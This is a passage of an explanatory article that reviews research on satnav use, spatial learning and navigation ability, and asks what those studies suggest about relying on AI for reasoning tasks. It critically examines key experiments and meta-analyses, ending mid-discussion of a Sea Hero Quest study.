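# What Research on Satnavs and Spatial Memory Suggests about Relying on AI to Reason

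## What is cognitive offloading, and why compare satnavs with AI?

Cognitive offloading is the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task. Writing a shopping list is an example, and so is following a satnav, the device or phone app that works out a route and gives turn-by-turn instructions. (Most research papers call it GPS, after the satellite system it uses.) For about twenty years, psychologists have studied how satnavs affect people's knowledge of places and their ability to find their own way. Now that AI systems can write, code and reason on request, researchers interested in how this help affects users often use the satnav studies to predict its effects.

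Cognitive offloading is usually defined as physical action that changes how much information a task requires a person to process, "so as to reduce cognitive demand" (Risko and Gilbert, *Cognitive Offloading*, 2016). Risko and Gilbert's opening examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. People offload because their memories are limited. Most can hold six or seven numbers in mind and hardly anyone can hold 47, an example from the press release that became Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* (2016). People offload when they believe, sometimes wrongly, that the aid will do better than their own abilities.

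The definition of cognitive offloading doesn't cover what a person knows afterwards. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested how offloading affects memory in three experiments with 172 participants each. On a tablet, participants copied arrangements of twelve pictures from one window to another, and could see only one window at a time. They could memorise several pictures per look, or offload by memorising almost nothing and looking back repeatedly. In the first experiment, half of them had to wait two seconds whenever they reopened the original. Those people looked back less, did worse at the copying, and remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test at the end. In the second experiment, the researchers announced the test beforehand, and offloading still hurt memory. In the third, some participants had to offload as much as possible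 but knew a test was coming, and they almost completely made up the loss. Offloading therefore impaired memory, but the effect depended partly on whether people were trying to learn.

### Doing well with a tool, and doing well without it

People arguing about satnavs and AI often confuse three outcomes that need to be measured separately. The first is aided performance, or how well someone does with the tool. A driver with a satnav arrives sooner, and a programmer with an AI assistant may finish sooner, but neither fact shows what the person has learned or can do alone. The second is what someone learns while using the tool, which experimenters measure by taking the tool away and testing the person on the same route or piece of code. The third is unaided ability after long use, or how well someone who has relied on a tool for years handles a new town or a new problem without it.

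Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, describe an experiment that would distinguish between the first two. Researchers would randomly assign learners to practise a task with or without a very good AI assistant. The assisted group should improve quickly and outperform the other group. The researchers would then remove the assistant. Macnamara and colleagues think the assisted group might then do worse than the others, because its high scores had hidden how little its members had learned. Their article is theoretical, and when they wrote it they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect a user's skill.

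Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, distinguish the side effects of offloading, such as poorer memory of whatever a person handed over, from transfer, which is how well the person later does the same kind of task without the aid. For example, a traveller could forget a satnav-guided route and still be able to plan the next one from a map. Most offloading research has dealt with side effects.

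Poor unaided ability can also come about in two ways. Failure to learn means that a person never gains some knowledge or skill because the tool did the work that would have produced it. Skill decay means losing a skill through lack of practice. A taxi driver who found her own way for twenty years, bought a satnav, and now gets lost without it would be an example of skill decay. Her teenage son, who has never travelled without one, may never have acquired the skill, and the two might get the same score on a single test. In medicine, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" for the loss of a capability and "never-skilling" for the failure to develop it. It adds "mis-skilling", which is picking up a distorted competence from an AI's mistakes.

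The distinction matters for evidence because failure to learn is much easier to study than decay. A researcher can test in one afternoon whether people fail to learn a place when they use a satnav, by sending half of them out with one and half without. To show decay, a researcher has to measure people's sense of direction before and after years of use. Comparing people at a single moment cannot show decay, because those with a poor sense of direction may be more likely to buy satnavs.

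Users can't be relied on to report the problem either. Someone who gives up the piano knows that she has stopped playing, but Macnamara and colleagues point out that a surgeon working with an AI assistant keeps operating successfully, and so has little reason to suspect that their own judgement has declined.

### A walk across town

The satnav studies measure several kinds of knowledge, which a single walk can illustrate. Suppose Ana has just moved to a town and walks from the station to the library after looking at the map on the station wall. She passes a clock tower, turns left at a bakery, crosses a bridge and turns right at a cinema.

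If Ana later recognises the clock tower and the bakery, she has landmark knowledge. If she can recite the turns in order, she has route knowledge. If she realises that the library stands almost directly behind the station, across the river, and that she has walked a long way round, she has layout knowledge, which researchers usually call survey knowledge. This mental layout is a cognitive map. If the bridge closes, Ana can use it to work out a detour she has never walked. Landmark, route and layout knowledge together make up her environmental knowledge.

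Researchers test landmark, route and layout knowledge in different ways. In *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task*, Kim and Bock (2020) had 60 young adults walk on a treadmill through a virtual city, following the same three routes ten times. After each round, the participants rated how familiar eighteen junctions looked (they had never passed half of them), put landmarks in order, and drew the routes. To test layout knowledge, they also drew lines from one destination towards the others. An older theory held that people learn landmarks first, then routes, and layout last. Kim and Bock found that all three kinds of knowledge grew together from the first round, though layout knowledge started lower than landmark knowledge and grew more slowly. If they are right, people can begin learning a place's layout on their first visit, so they can miss a chance to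 learn it even then.

The next morning Ana sets off for the library again, and she could find it in two ways. With a response strategy, she follows learned turns, going left at the bakery and right at the cinema. This is quick and takes little thought, but if she starts from a friend's house and reaches the bakery from the opposite side, turning left takes her the wrong way. With a spatial strategy, she relies on where landmarks are in relation to one another (the library is over the river, a little to the right of the clock tower), so she can start from anywhere.

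The two strategies depend on different parts of the brain. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) explain in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* that the spatial strategy needs the hippocampus, a region that also supports memory for events. The response strategy needs the caudate nucleus, which is also involved in habits such as riding a bicycle. Damage to either system impairs the strategy that depends on it but not the other.

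If Ana instead uses a satnav for that first walk, she hears "turn left in 100 metres" and turns left. The map on the station wall showed where the town's features were in relation to each other, while the instruction gives only the next move from where she is standing. Scientific American's *How GPS Weakens Memory*, an opinion article by researchers promoting a different kind of navigation app, calls people in her position "passive passengers". Dahmani and Bohbot are more measured, and compare following a satnav to learning by the response strategy. Even that comparison is loose, because someone who navigates by learned turns has memorised them, whereas Ana can forget each turn as soon as she has made it.

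She may still learn something. In the first two rounds of Kim and Bock's experiment, the experimenter told the walkers which way to go at every junction, much as a satnav would, and their knowledge still seems to have grown from the start. However, they faced a test after every round.

### How satnavs became the usual comparison

Satnavs were in wide use long before AI assistants. *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* cites an iiMedia count of more than 300 million monthly users of navigation apps in China alone in early 2019. In 2020, Dahmani and Bohbot called the devices ubiquitous. Some adults have now used a satnav for as long as they have been driving, which is far longer than anyone has used a chatbot.

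Navigation also has right answers. Two examiners will agree on how many degrees off a person is when pointing to an unseen station, but they may well disagree about the quality of an argument. Because the spatial strategy needs the hippocampus, researchers know where in the brain to look if the habit of using that strategy weakens. A satnav also takes over nearly all of the work. Florean and colleagues class it as a strong form of offloading because it automates the basic components of wayfinding, which is choosing and following a route.

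There was much less research on AI's cognitive effects, at least until recently. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers that looked for cognitive harm from digital devices. Only 21 of them concerned AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports and rarely cited the findings on older technologies. The database searches ended in August 2025, and the AI literature has grown since.

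Risko gave grounds for the comparison in 2016, when he said that similar principles apply to pen and paper, GPS and smartphones. Recent papers extend the list to AI, some more carefully than others. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment on how well programmers understand code when a language model helps them, does so in a few sentences. It starts with Risko and Gilbert's definition, describes the picture-copying experiments, cites Dahmani and Bohbot for possible long-term effects, and then presents generative AI as a new tool for offloading. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), which concerns when students should get access to AI, cites a different satnav finding, that drivers with GPS are quicker at first but tend to be slower when they later drive without it. It then discusses AI and search engines.

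Both papers compare AI with satnavs, but they draw on different outcomes of satnav use. The first relies on a claim about general ability after years of use, which rests on a study of 50 drivers, only 13 of whom were retested three years later. The second refers to drivers who had not learned particular routes. Florean and colleagues cite the 50-driver study, among others, and describe worries about long-term harm as "mainly speculative".

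Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, gives a stronger reason for the comparison by proposing what satnavs and AI have in common. He calls a tool complementary if its users stay competent without it, as he thinks map readers do, and competitive if they come to depend on it. He classes satnavs as competitive because they don't show how they get from a position to a route, which leaves users nothing to rebuild in their heads. He classes language models as complementary for people who reconstruct and check the answers, and competitive for people who merely accept them. The theory includes a mathematical model, but Krakauer had no data for placing each tool in the scheme and estimated the positions himself.

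Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite the satnav evidence in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* but argue against relying on it. They list Dahmani and Bohbot's result among the signs that offloading has drawbacks, but also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This finding is also a correlation, and it covers technology in general. Margondai and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether generative AI will follow the same pattern as earlier tools such as calculators.

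### What an argument from a test case needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the familiar case in an analogy the source and the unfamiliar one the target. An analogical argument starts from known similarities between the two and concludes that a further feature of the source plausibly belongs to the target too. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and more similarities do not always make it more probable, because many are irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" and "is the same length as" have the same logical properties, but nobody would infer from flocks of white swans that lines of equal length gather in groups.

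The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions for judging arguments from analogy, and two of them apply to comparing satnavs with AI. First, the similarities between the two cases must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer. Second, no known difference between the cases may affect anything essential to producing that feature. Some philosophers find the causal condition too strict, since a strong statistical link has sometimes been enough for a good prediction, but it is hard to improve on as a working rule for psychology.

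The argument from satnavs to AI depends first on a sound finding about satnavs. If heavy users navigate badly only because bad navigators become heavy users, there is no effect of satnavs to extend to AI. The argument also depends on satnavs and chatbots sharing the features that produced the finding. Other similarities, such as both running on a phone, are irrelevant. Suppose Ana failed to learn the town because the satnav made each choice that would have forced her to notice where she was. The relevant question about a student using AI is then whether it made the choices that would have forced him to understand the problem. If he has the AI check a proof he wrote himself, the answer may be no, and the satnav finding would give little reason to worry about him.

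Modest conclusions about AI are also easier to justify from satnav research than bold ones. The claim that people who let an AI solve a problem learn less about that problem requires far less extrapolation than the claim that years of using AI weaken the ability to reason.

Similarities between satnavs and AI don't prove that the two affect people in the same way. Researchers can test the modest conclusion about AI directly, and some have done so by giving people an AI assistant for an hour, taking it away and then setting a quiz. An older test case would help most with the bold conclusion, because generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years. Unfortunately, that is also where the satnav evidence is thinnest.

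## Do people learn less about a place when a satnav guides them?

On average they do, though the difference is small and some careful experiments have found none. Satnav users usually learn less than people who plan their route from a paper map, but the results are mixed when researchers compare them with people who wander freely or ride as passengers.

In the best-known experiment, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) asked 66 people to walk to six destinations in a city, each at the end of a route of about 140 to 300 metres with three turns. Twenty-two used a mobile phone with GPS, 23 used an A4 paper map, and a researcher walked the other 21 along the routes before they had to find the way alone. Jarrett (2008) reported in *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* that the phone users walked further and more slowly than the map users, stopped more often, and drew worse sketch maps afterwards.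 The people who had already walked the routes did best. *GPS use and navigation ability*, a review of 23 studies by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), reports that this group also estimated directions better than the phone users. The groups did not differ in whether they reached their destinations.

The people who did best were on their second visit to each route, while everyone else was on their first, so it is fairer to compare the phone with the paper map. Even in that comparison, the phone users may have done worse partly because of the phones available in 2008. Ishikawa's group noted that the screen was often too small to show the walker and the destination together, and that the participants were not used to the technology. But in another comparison with a paper map, which Ishikawa published in 2019, satnav users again took longer, walked further and strayed more often, though this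 time they estimated directions as well as the map users did.

In a 2006 experiment by Stefan Münzer's group, first-time visitors who used a navigation device learned "virtually nothing about the spatial configuration" of the place (quoted in Nova, *Navigation Assistance and Spatial Learning*, 2006). Those who used a map learned the layout and remembered the route almost perfectly. Münzer's group attributed the difference to effort, since a map reader has to work out how a bird's-eye view corresponds to the street ahead and then choose a turn.

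In *Navigation assistance* (2012), Münzer, Zimmer and Baus compared different navigation displays. They took high-school students, 84 in one experiment and 48 in another, on a set tour of a university campus that none of them had visited before. In the first experiment, some students saw directions drawn on an eye-level view of the path, while others saw them within a wider view that included the surrounding layout. The students with the eye-level view kept to the route better than the others but learned less of the layout, as measured by direction estimates and sketch maps. In the second experiment, directions on map fragments kept students on the route whether the map always had north at the top or turned as they did. Every student had a device, so the experiments don't show how much they would have learned without one.

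Driving simulators and virtual towns let researchers remove the aid and test people on the same streets. Fenech, Drews and Bakdash (2010), in *The Effects of Acoustic Turn-by-turn Navigation on Wayfinding*, had people drive one simulated route twice. Some had no guidance on either drive. Others heard turn-by-turn directions on the first drive and had to repeat the route from memory on the second. The guided drivers took longer on the repeat drive and were worse at recognising scenes, as Topete, He and colleagues (2024) recount in *How is GPS used?*

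Aaron Gardony and Holly Taylor, psychologists at Tufts University, had each participant explore virtual neighbourhoods with and without an aid that gave a spoken direction every five seconds. People got from point to point equally well either way, according to Tufts Now's *Dumb and Dumber, Thanks to GPS* (2014), but with the aid they recalled fewer landmarks, pointed less accurately from one landmark to another and drew poorer maps. Because Gardony and Taylor compared each person with themselves, a poor sense of direction among satnav users can't explain the result. However, most satnavs give directions far less often, so the experiment may exaggerate how much they reduce learning about a place.

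Hejtmánek, Oravcová and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial knowledge impairment after GPS guided navigation*, tracked people's eyes as they moved through a virtual town with a satnav-like map on the screen. The longer people looked at the map, the less accurate their knowledge of the town was, and the longer the paths they took once the map was gone. Differences in cognitive skill did not explain these results. But participants chose how long to look, and less confident navigators looked more, so this laboratory finding is still a correlation.

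### Experiments that found no harm

Miola and colleagues list two experiments in which satnav users did better than others, but both are weak evidence that satnavs help people learn a place. In Sönmez and Önder (2019), satnav users drew more paths on their maps than people who had asked for directions, but they did no better on landmarks or any other measure. In Johansson and colleagues (2013), satnav users estimated directions better than people without an aid, but they kept their satnavs during the test, so it measured their performance with the aid.

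*Motoric Engagement, But Not Decision-making, During Encoding Influences Route Memory* (Sivashankar, He and colleagues, 2024) presented a stronger challenge after the review's search had ended. The researchers put 50 students at the University of Bordeaux into virtual-reality versions of twelve cities for 40 seconds each. In four cities the students went wherever they liked in search of a gold star, in four they followed a yellow line to the star, and in four they watched a video of a journey. The researchers then put them back at the starting point and asked them to retrace the route.

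Students retraced the routes they had chosen and the routes they had followed equally well. The data were about six times more likely if the two conditions were equal than if they differed. In both conditions, students did better than after watching the video, by about a third of a standard deviation. Sivashankar and colleagues had expected guidance to impair learning, and they concluded that steering mattered more than deciding where to go. But students only had to repeat a route seconds after travelling it, not point to an unseen building or find a detour. Münzer's device users learned routes better than they learned the layout.

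Seminati, Hadnett-Hunter and colleagues (2022), in *Multisensory GPS impact on spatial representation*, tested something closer to layout. Thirty-four adults drove through a virtual city of about 350 by 400 metres with a spoken satnav, an on-screen satnav or both. In a fourth condition, they had no satnav and sat at the wheel while the car drove itself. The researchers then hid the city, leaving only a distant skyline, and asked people to drive to a landmark they had passed. People missed the landmark by a median of 104 metres with the on-screen satnav, 96 metres after the self-driving ride and 90 metres with speech and screen together. The on-screen satnav was significantly worse than the other two, while spoken directions alone made no reliable difference.

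People riding in a self-driving car neither steer nor choose the route, so they might be expected to learn little about a place. It is odd that a screen should make people who were steering learn even less. Not making decisions can't explain the difference, because the passengers made none either.

### Why guided travellers might learn less

The most common explanation is that a satnav makes the decisions for the driver. Bakdash, Linkenauger and Proffitt (2008), in *Comparing decision-making and control for learning a virtual environment*, tested the effects of choosing a route and steering separately. Some people explored a virtual city by doing both. Others chose the route but had no control over the movement. The rest steered with a joystick while following directions, which is roughly what a driver with a satnav does. When they later had to point to places in the city, the people who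 had only chosen the route were as accurate as those who had done both, and those who had only steered were much worse. In an experiment on the same question, reported in *Guided Navigation Impairs Spatial Knowledge* (Bakdash, 2020), the people who chose did better by more than 0.8 of a standard deviation. With a difference that large, the average chooser would do better than almost four in five of the people who only followed directions.

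That is a big effect, and it seems to contradict Sivashankar's. Experiments by Elizabeth Chrastil and William Warren help to reconcile the two, because they measured different kinds of knowledge separately. In *Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation* (2013), people learned where eight objects stood in a virtual hedge maze by walking through it, riding through it in a wheelchair or watching a video. Some chose their own path and some did not. The bodily sensations of walking helped people learn the layout more than choosing a path did. In a companion paper (2015), Chrastil and Warren tested whether people knew which places connect to which by asking them to take the shortest route to a landmark, and found that choosing a path was the main thing that helped.

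How much travellers lose by handing over decisions probably depends on what they need to know later. They may repeat the same route almost as well, which fits Sivashankar's result, but they do worse at working out a new route from parts of old ones. The effect on their knowledge of the layout is less clear, because making decisions mattered a great deal in Bakdash's city and much less in Chrastil and Warren's maze. One possible reason is that Bakdash's participants used a joystick, so they couldn't learn anything from walking. If so, a pedestrian with a satnav can still learn some of the layout by walking, which a driver can't do.

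Gardony and Taylor instead prefer the explanation that the aid competes for attention. Taylor told Tufts Now that a satnav draws attention away from the environment. Someone holding "slightly to the right in 100 feet" in mind has less capacity left for the street. In a later experiment that tested this directly, people travelled through virtual towns with or without an aid, and with their attention either free or divided. Dividing their attention alone made their memory of the towns worse. The aid also made it worse when their attention was free, but had no further effect when their attention was already divided.

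This is good evidence for the attention account. If the aid harmed memory in some other way, such as by taking over decisions, that harm should add to the harm from distraction. A sceptic could answer that the distracted travellers already remembered too little for the aid to make their memory much worse. Seminati's results also fit the attention account, since people had to look at the screen that impaired their learning, and the passengers who did better than its users had no device to distract them.

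Fenech and colleagues proposed a slightly different explanation, inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice things in plain view because nothing makes them attend. A driver waiting for a satnav's voice may not notice the church at a turning, even when facing it, because they don't need to look for it. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* (2013), Ishikawa and Takahashi compared a tool that showed people the route with a paper map that did not. People using the tool followed the route but remembered the scenes along it poorly. An outdoor eye-tracking study of pedestrians, *Which egocentric direction suffers from visual attention during aided wayfinding?* (2018), found that people using a navigation system looked ahead less than people without one.

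This explanation is hard to test separately from the one about decisions, because choosing a turn gives a traveller a reason to look. People using Ishikawa and Takahashi's tool didn't have to plan, and they also remembered scenes poorly, but the comparison can't show whether they would have noticed more if something else had made them look around. Sivashankar's yellow line on the road made the choices for people but kept their eyes on the street, which may be why it did so little harm.

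### What the studies add up to

Miola and colleagues searched three databases in December 2022, screened 598 records and kept 23 studies, 11 experimental and 12 correlational. Eighteen had numbers they could combine in a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies. They converted every result to a correlation (r), where a negative number means more satnav use goes with worse performance.

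| Outcome | Pooled r | 95% confidence interval | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | -.18 | -.28 to -.08 | about 3% |
| Sense of direction (self-rated) | -.25 | -.39 to -.12 | about 6% |
| Wayfinding | .07 (not significant) | -.28 to .41 | under 1% |

An r of -.18 means that if we picked one guided and one unguided visitor at random from equal-sized groups and tested how well they knew a town, the unguided visitor would do better about 60 times in 100. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 55 to 66 times, and the figure would be 50 if satnavs made no difference. The difference would be hard to notice among one's friends, and plenty of satnav users know a place better than people who found their own way.

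The -.18 does not measure the effect of guidance alone, because it pools experiments with correlational studies, and the two kinds had different results. Six experiments tested environmental knowledge. Satnav users did worse in two (Ishikawa's in 2008 and Münzer's in 2012), better in two (Sönmez's and Johansson's) and no differently in two (Fajnerová's in 2018 and Ishikawa's in 2019). Fajnerová and colleagues gave people smart glasses with satnav directions for three months, so their experiment tested lasting ability more than learning of one place. By contrast, all five studies that correlated satnav use with environmental knowledge found a negative relationship.

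The even split among the review's experiments does not mean that satnavs help people learn as often as they hinder them. Johansson's participants had their satnavs during the test, Sönmez's did better on only one measure, and Münzer's students all used a device. The review also leaves out Münzer's 2006 experiment, Fenech's and Gardony's, and in all three guided people learned less. It may have missed them because its search required "GPS" or "global positioning system" and some researchers write "navigational aid" instead. Adding these three and Sivashankar's later result would make the count five worse, two better and three no different.

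The quality ratings are also a concern. Miola and colleagues judged seven of the 23 studies to have a low risk of bias, eleven a moderate risk and five a high risk. All seven low-risk studies were correlational, so they can't show what caused what. For ten of the eleven experiments, there was no information on whether the measures were reliable, and only seven clearly assigned people to groups at random. No blinding was reported for any of them. The people scoring sketch maps could have been blinded, even though participants would know whether they were using a satnav. Miola and colleagues add that their checklist was made for health research and fits these studies imperfectly, so some of the experiments' poor marks may be too harsh.

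The wayfinding figure is the least informative of the three. Its confidence interval runs from a clear disadvantage to a large advantage, and eight of the nine wayfinding experiments measured performance while people were using the satnav. In six of those eight, the satnav users did better than the others, which is evidence that satnavs help people arrive. The review found little on how well people find their way afterwards with the satnav off, and notes this as a gap.

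The figure for sense of direction comes almost entirely from questionnaires in which people rated their own navigation and reported their satnav use. Four of the five correlational studies of environmental knowledge also asked people how much they used or depended on a satnav in daily life, then tested them in a virtual environment. The results therefore show how well regular users learn a new place, not how much anyone learns on a particular guided journey. Heavy users did worse, though that may only be because people who are worse at navigating choose to rely on a satnav more.

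## Does habitual satnav use weaken unaided navigation?

Habitual satnav use may weaken unaided navigation, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people learn less about a place while a satnav guides them. Heavy satnav users do a little worse on some tests of unaided navigation, but two of the largest studies found no difference. The bigger problem is that people in nearly all of this research chose how much to use a satnav, so poor navigation may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

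Dahmani and Bohbot's study comes up repeatedly. Its tests are ingenious, and its own data can be used to check the argument behind its claim about cause and effect.

### Fifty drivers in two mazes

Dahmani and Bohbot recruited 60 adults aged 19 to 35 in Montreal and excluded ten, six of whom turned out not to be regular drivers. The remaining 50 all drove at least four days a week. The researchers interviewed them in detail about their satnav use over the years to estimate each person's lifetime hours. Participants then filled in questionnaires about how often they relied on a satnav in various situations and how dependent on it they felt.

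Participants were tested without a satnav in two virtual mazes. The first has a central platform with twelve paths leading off it like the spokes of a wheel, and pyramids, trees and mountains in the distance. Participants choose between two neighbouring paths at a time, only one of which has an object at the end. They repeat the six pairs until they choose correctly at least 11 times out of 12.

They can learn the pairs in two ways. With a response strategy, they might remember "when I see the pyramids, go left", and with a spatial strategy, that the object lies a little to the right of the pyramids. Both strategies work until the researchers pair the paths differently, so that a path that was on the left of its pair is now on the right. The objects haven't moved, so someone who remembers where the object is in relation to the pyramids still finds it, while someone who learned to go left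 takes the wrong path. Everyone does two rounds with the new pairs, and the second also shows whether people learn from their mistakes in the first.

The other maze has eight paths. Barriers close four of them, and participants collect objects from the other four. The barriers then disappear, and participants have to find the remaining objects by avoiding the paths they have already visited. Once they can do this without mistakes, the researchers raise a wall around the maze that hides the landscape. This time the spatial strategy works worse, because the landmarks it relies on are hidden, while someone who has been counting paths from the starting position can carry on as before. Afterwards, participants drew a map of the maze and explained in an interview how they had solved it. Two raters used the interviews to score how far each person had used a spatial strategy, and they agreed 98%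 of the time.

The design is clever because the two mazes favour different strategies. If years of following a satnav push people towards the response strategy, heavy users should do worse when the paths are paired differently and better when the landmarks are removed. Someone who was merely bored, or bad at computer mazes, would do worse on both.

The table shows how the results correlated with hours of satnav use. The left-hand column covers all 50 drivers at the first testing. The right-hand column covers the 13 who came back three years later, and correlates their hours of use since the first testing with the change in their scores. An asterisk marks the correlations Dahmani and Bohbot counted as significant.

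| Measure | Lifetime hours and score (50 drivers) | Hours since first testing and change in score (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, round one | -.22* | .05 |
| New pairs, round two | -.08 | -.68* |
| Map of the maze | -.22* | -.52* |
| Use of a spatial strategy | -.20* | -.27 |
| Landmarks used | -.21* | -.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | -.26* | -.57 |
| Errors with landmarks hidden | .04 | .02 |

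At the first testing, people with more hours of satnav use noticed fewer landmarks, drew slightly poorer maps and were a little less likely to use a spatial strategy. The correlations were about -.2, so satnav use and test scores shared roughly 4% to 7% of their variance. Heavy users learned both mazes as quickly as anyone else. They did no better than light users when the wall went up, although they should have if they were relying more on counted turns, so only half of the predicted pattern appeared.

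### Thirteen people, three years later

Dahmani and Bohbot had not originally planned a follow-up, but about three years later they invited all 50 drivers back. Most of the drivers had been students, and many had left the city or could not be reached. The 13 who returned had been much like the others at the first testing. The researchers calculated how much each person's scores had changed, adjusting for their starting scores and earlier satnav use.

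The correlations were far larger this time. A correlation of -.68 would mean that hours of satnav use accounted for almost half of the variation in how people's scores changed on round two of the new pairs, and the -.52 for the maps would mean about a quarter.

With 13 people, though, one or two individuals can change such figures a lot. The confidence interval for the -.68 runs from -.91, an almost perfect relationship, to -.10, a negligible one. The landmark results also look unstable. The correlation of -.32 for landmarks used was significant, while the much stronger -.57 for landmarks noticed was not, because its interval ran from -.95 to .61.

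At the first testing, more satnav hours went with poorer scores on round one but had almost no relation to scores on round two. At follow-up, this pattern reversed. Dahmani and Bohbot rightly point out that round two also measures how flexibly people learn from their mistakes, but round one is the purer test of which strategy someone used, and its correlation with satnav hours at follow-up was .05. Each round had only four choices, so a person's score could rise or fall by only a few points.

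A negative correlation between satnav use and change in performance also doesn't prove that anybody got worse. The participants had done these mazes before, and if all 13 had improved on their second attempt, with light users improving most, the correlations would look the same as if heavy users had declined.

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 55 correlations between eleven maze measures and five measures of satnav use, and marked 16 as significant. If satnav use had nothing to do with navigation, we would expect about three to be significant by chance. All 16 are also in the direction the researchers predicted. But the correlations aren't independent, because they come from the same people, the measures of satnav use overlap, and one of the maze scores is the sum of two others. A few heavy users who happened to be poor at mazes could have produced many significant results.

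The researchers also used one-tailed intervals, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. In the usual two-tailed test, a correlation among 50 people has to reach about .28 to be significant. Nine of the 16 significant results came from the first testing, and only one of those was that large (-.33, between feeling dependent on a satnav and round two). Dahmani and Bohbot argue that their method, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, corrects for the number of tests. It can if researchers resample all the tests together, but calculating an interval for each correlation separately does not correct for the other 54.

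The findings may still be right. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from the follow-up and ask for a larger replication. But their title states that habitual satnav use "negatively impacts" spatial memory, and they conclude that the relationship is probably causal.

### Did poor navigation come first?

Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that satnav use probably damaged spatial memory and not the reverse. They reason that if people used satnavs to make up for poor spatial memory, they would presumably know they were bad at finding their way, so heavy users would rate their own sense of direction lower than light users do. In this study, self-rated sense of direction had no relationship with lifetime hours of satnav use (r = .07) or with how often people relied on a satnav (r = -.01).

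The argument works only if people's ratings reflect their real ability, and the same study's results are good reason to doubt that they do. The ratings predicted none of the results in the eight-path maze. In the twelve-path maze, people who thought they had a good sense of direction learned the original pairs faster but then did worse on the new ones (r = -.25 for both rounds together). Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that these people may have been falsely confident. If so, others may be weak navigators without knowing it, and they could still come to use a satnav more, perhaps because they keep arriving late without one.

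Self-rated sense of direction did correlate with one of the satnav measures, the feeling of dependence (r = -.58). But that questionnaire includes a question about whether people easily get lost in new places without a satnav, and a yes reflects their navigation ability as much as their satnav use. Dahmani and Bohbot adjusted for self-rated sense of direction when they used this measure, but the adjustment can remove only as much of the problem as the ratings capture.

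At follow-up, the researchers used changes in the ratings to make the same argument. If people had turned to satnavs because their spatial memory was failing, the heaviest users should have lost confidence over the three years. The correlation between satnav use and change in confidence was .29, with an interval from -.92 to .98. That interval includes almost every possible correlation, so the result can't show whether heavier users lost confidence.

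The three-year gap also doesn't show whether satnav use or the change in scores came first, because both built up over the same period. People whose spatial memory worsened in the first year, and who then relied on a satnav for the next two, would produce the same pattern that Dahmani and Bohbot found.

A third factor, such as anxiety, could also lead to both heavier satnav use and weaker unaided navigation. Topete and colleagues found that people who depended more on satnavs were more anxious about getting lost (r = .43) and less inclined to explore (r = -.28). An anxious person who avoids unfamiliar streets gets less practice at finding her way, whether or not she uses a satnav.

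### Feeling lost and being lost

Results from studies of larger groups depend heavily on whether researchers asked people about their navigation or tested it. People who use satnavs a lot tend to report a poor sense of direction, as Miola and colleagues' meta-analysis also found. The difference between heavy and light users often shrinks or disappears when researchers set them a navigation task.

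In two preregistered studies by Topete and colleagues, a total of 249 young adults in California answered questions about their satnav use and sense of direction. Those who used turn-by-turn directions more rated their sense of direction lower (r = -.46), and feeling dependent on satnavs had a stronger correlation with a low rating (r = -.56). Ratings were not significantly related to using satnavs for estimates of journey time and traffic, or for looking over a route before setting off.

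Only the 61 people who came to the laboratory took a navigation test. They followed routes through a virtual campus to learn the positions of eight buildings, then pointed from each building to the others and placed all eight on a blank map. People who felt more dependent on satnavs did worse (r = -.34). The correlation with use of turn-by-turn directions was -.23 and not significant. A group of 61 is too small to tell -.23 from -.34, so these results don't show that using a satnav is harmless and only dependence matters. The study had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about .35 or stronger.

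That figure came from earlier research with the same virtual campus. In 2019, Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues reported in *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities* that frequent satnav users learned a virtual place less well. Frequent users were also worse at mental rotation (turning an object round in the mind) and at imagining a scene from another position. Once the researchers took these two abilities into account, satnav use had no further relationship with learning. They proposed that long-term satnav use weakens these abilities, which then makes it harder to learn new places.

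The results would fit equally well if poor spatial skills led people to use satnavs. People who have always been poor at mental rotation may find new places confusing and buy a satnav to help. Ruginski and colleagues adjusted for existing navigation ability, but they relied on people's own ratings, a weakness that Dahmani and Bohbot's argument shares. They also measured satnav use with a single question. Topete and colleagues used a longer questionnaire about satnav dependence and found no significant relationship with mental rotation among 188 people, or with perspective-taking among 61.

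Toru Ishikawa's 2019 study, in which satnav users estimated directions about as well as map users, also looked at how long people had used satnavs in their cars. Those who had used them more took less efficient routes and remembered the shape of the routes less well. This held after he allowed for sense of direction and for abilities such as mental rotation, some of which he tested directly, which is better than relying on ratings alone. But as Topete and colleagues point out, the navigation test had only three trials, so one bad day could have greatly affected a person's score. Participants also had a phone or a paper map with them, so the results don't show how well they would have navigated with neither.

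The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from a study that used the mobile game Sea Hero Quest. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of more than 800 Americans with an average age of 26. Players study a map with several numbered goals, close it, then steer a boat to the goals in order from memory. The researchers measured how far each player travelled over four levels, since better navigators take shorter routes, and adjusted for how well the player could handle the boat. Scores on this game have predicted how well people find their way in London and Paris.

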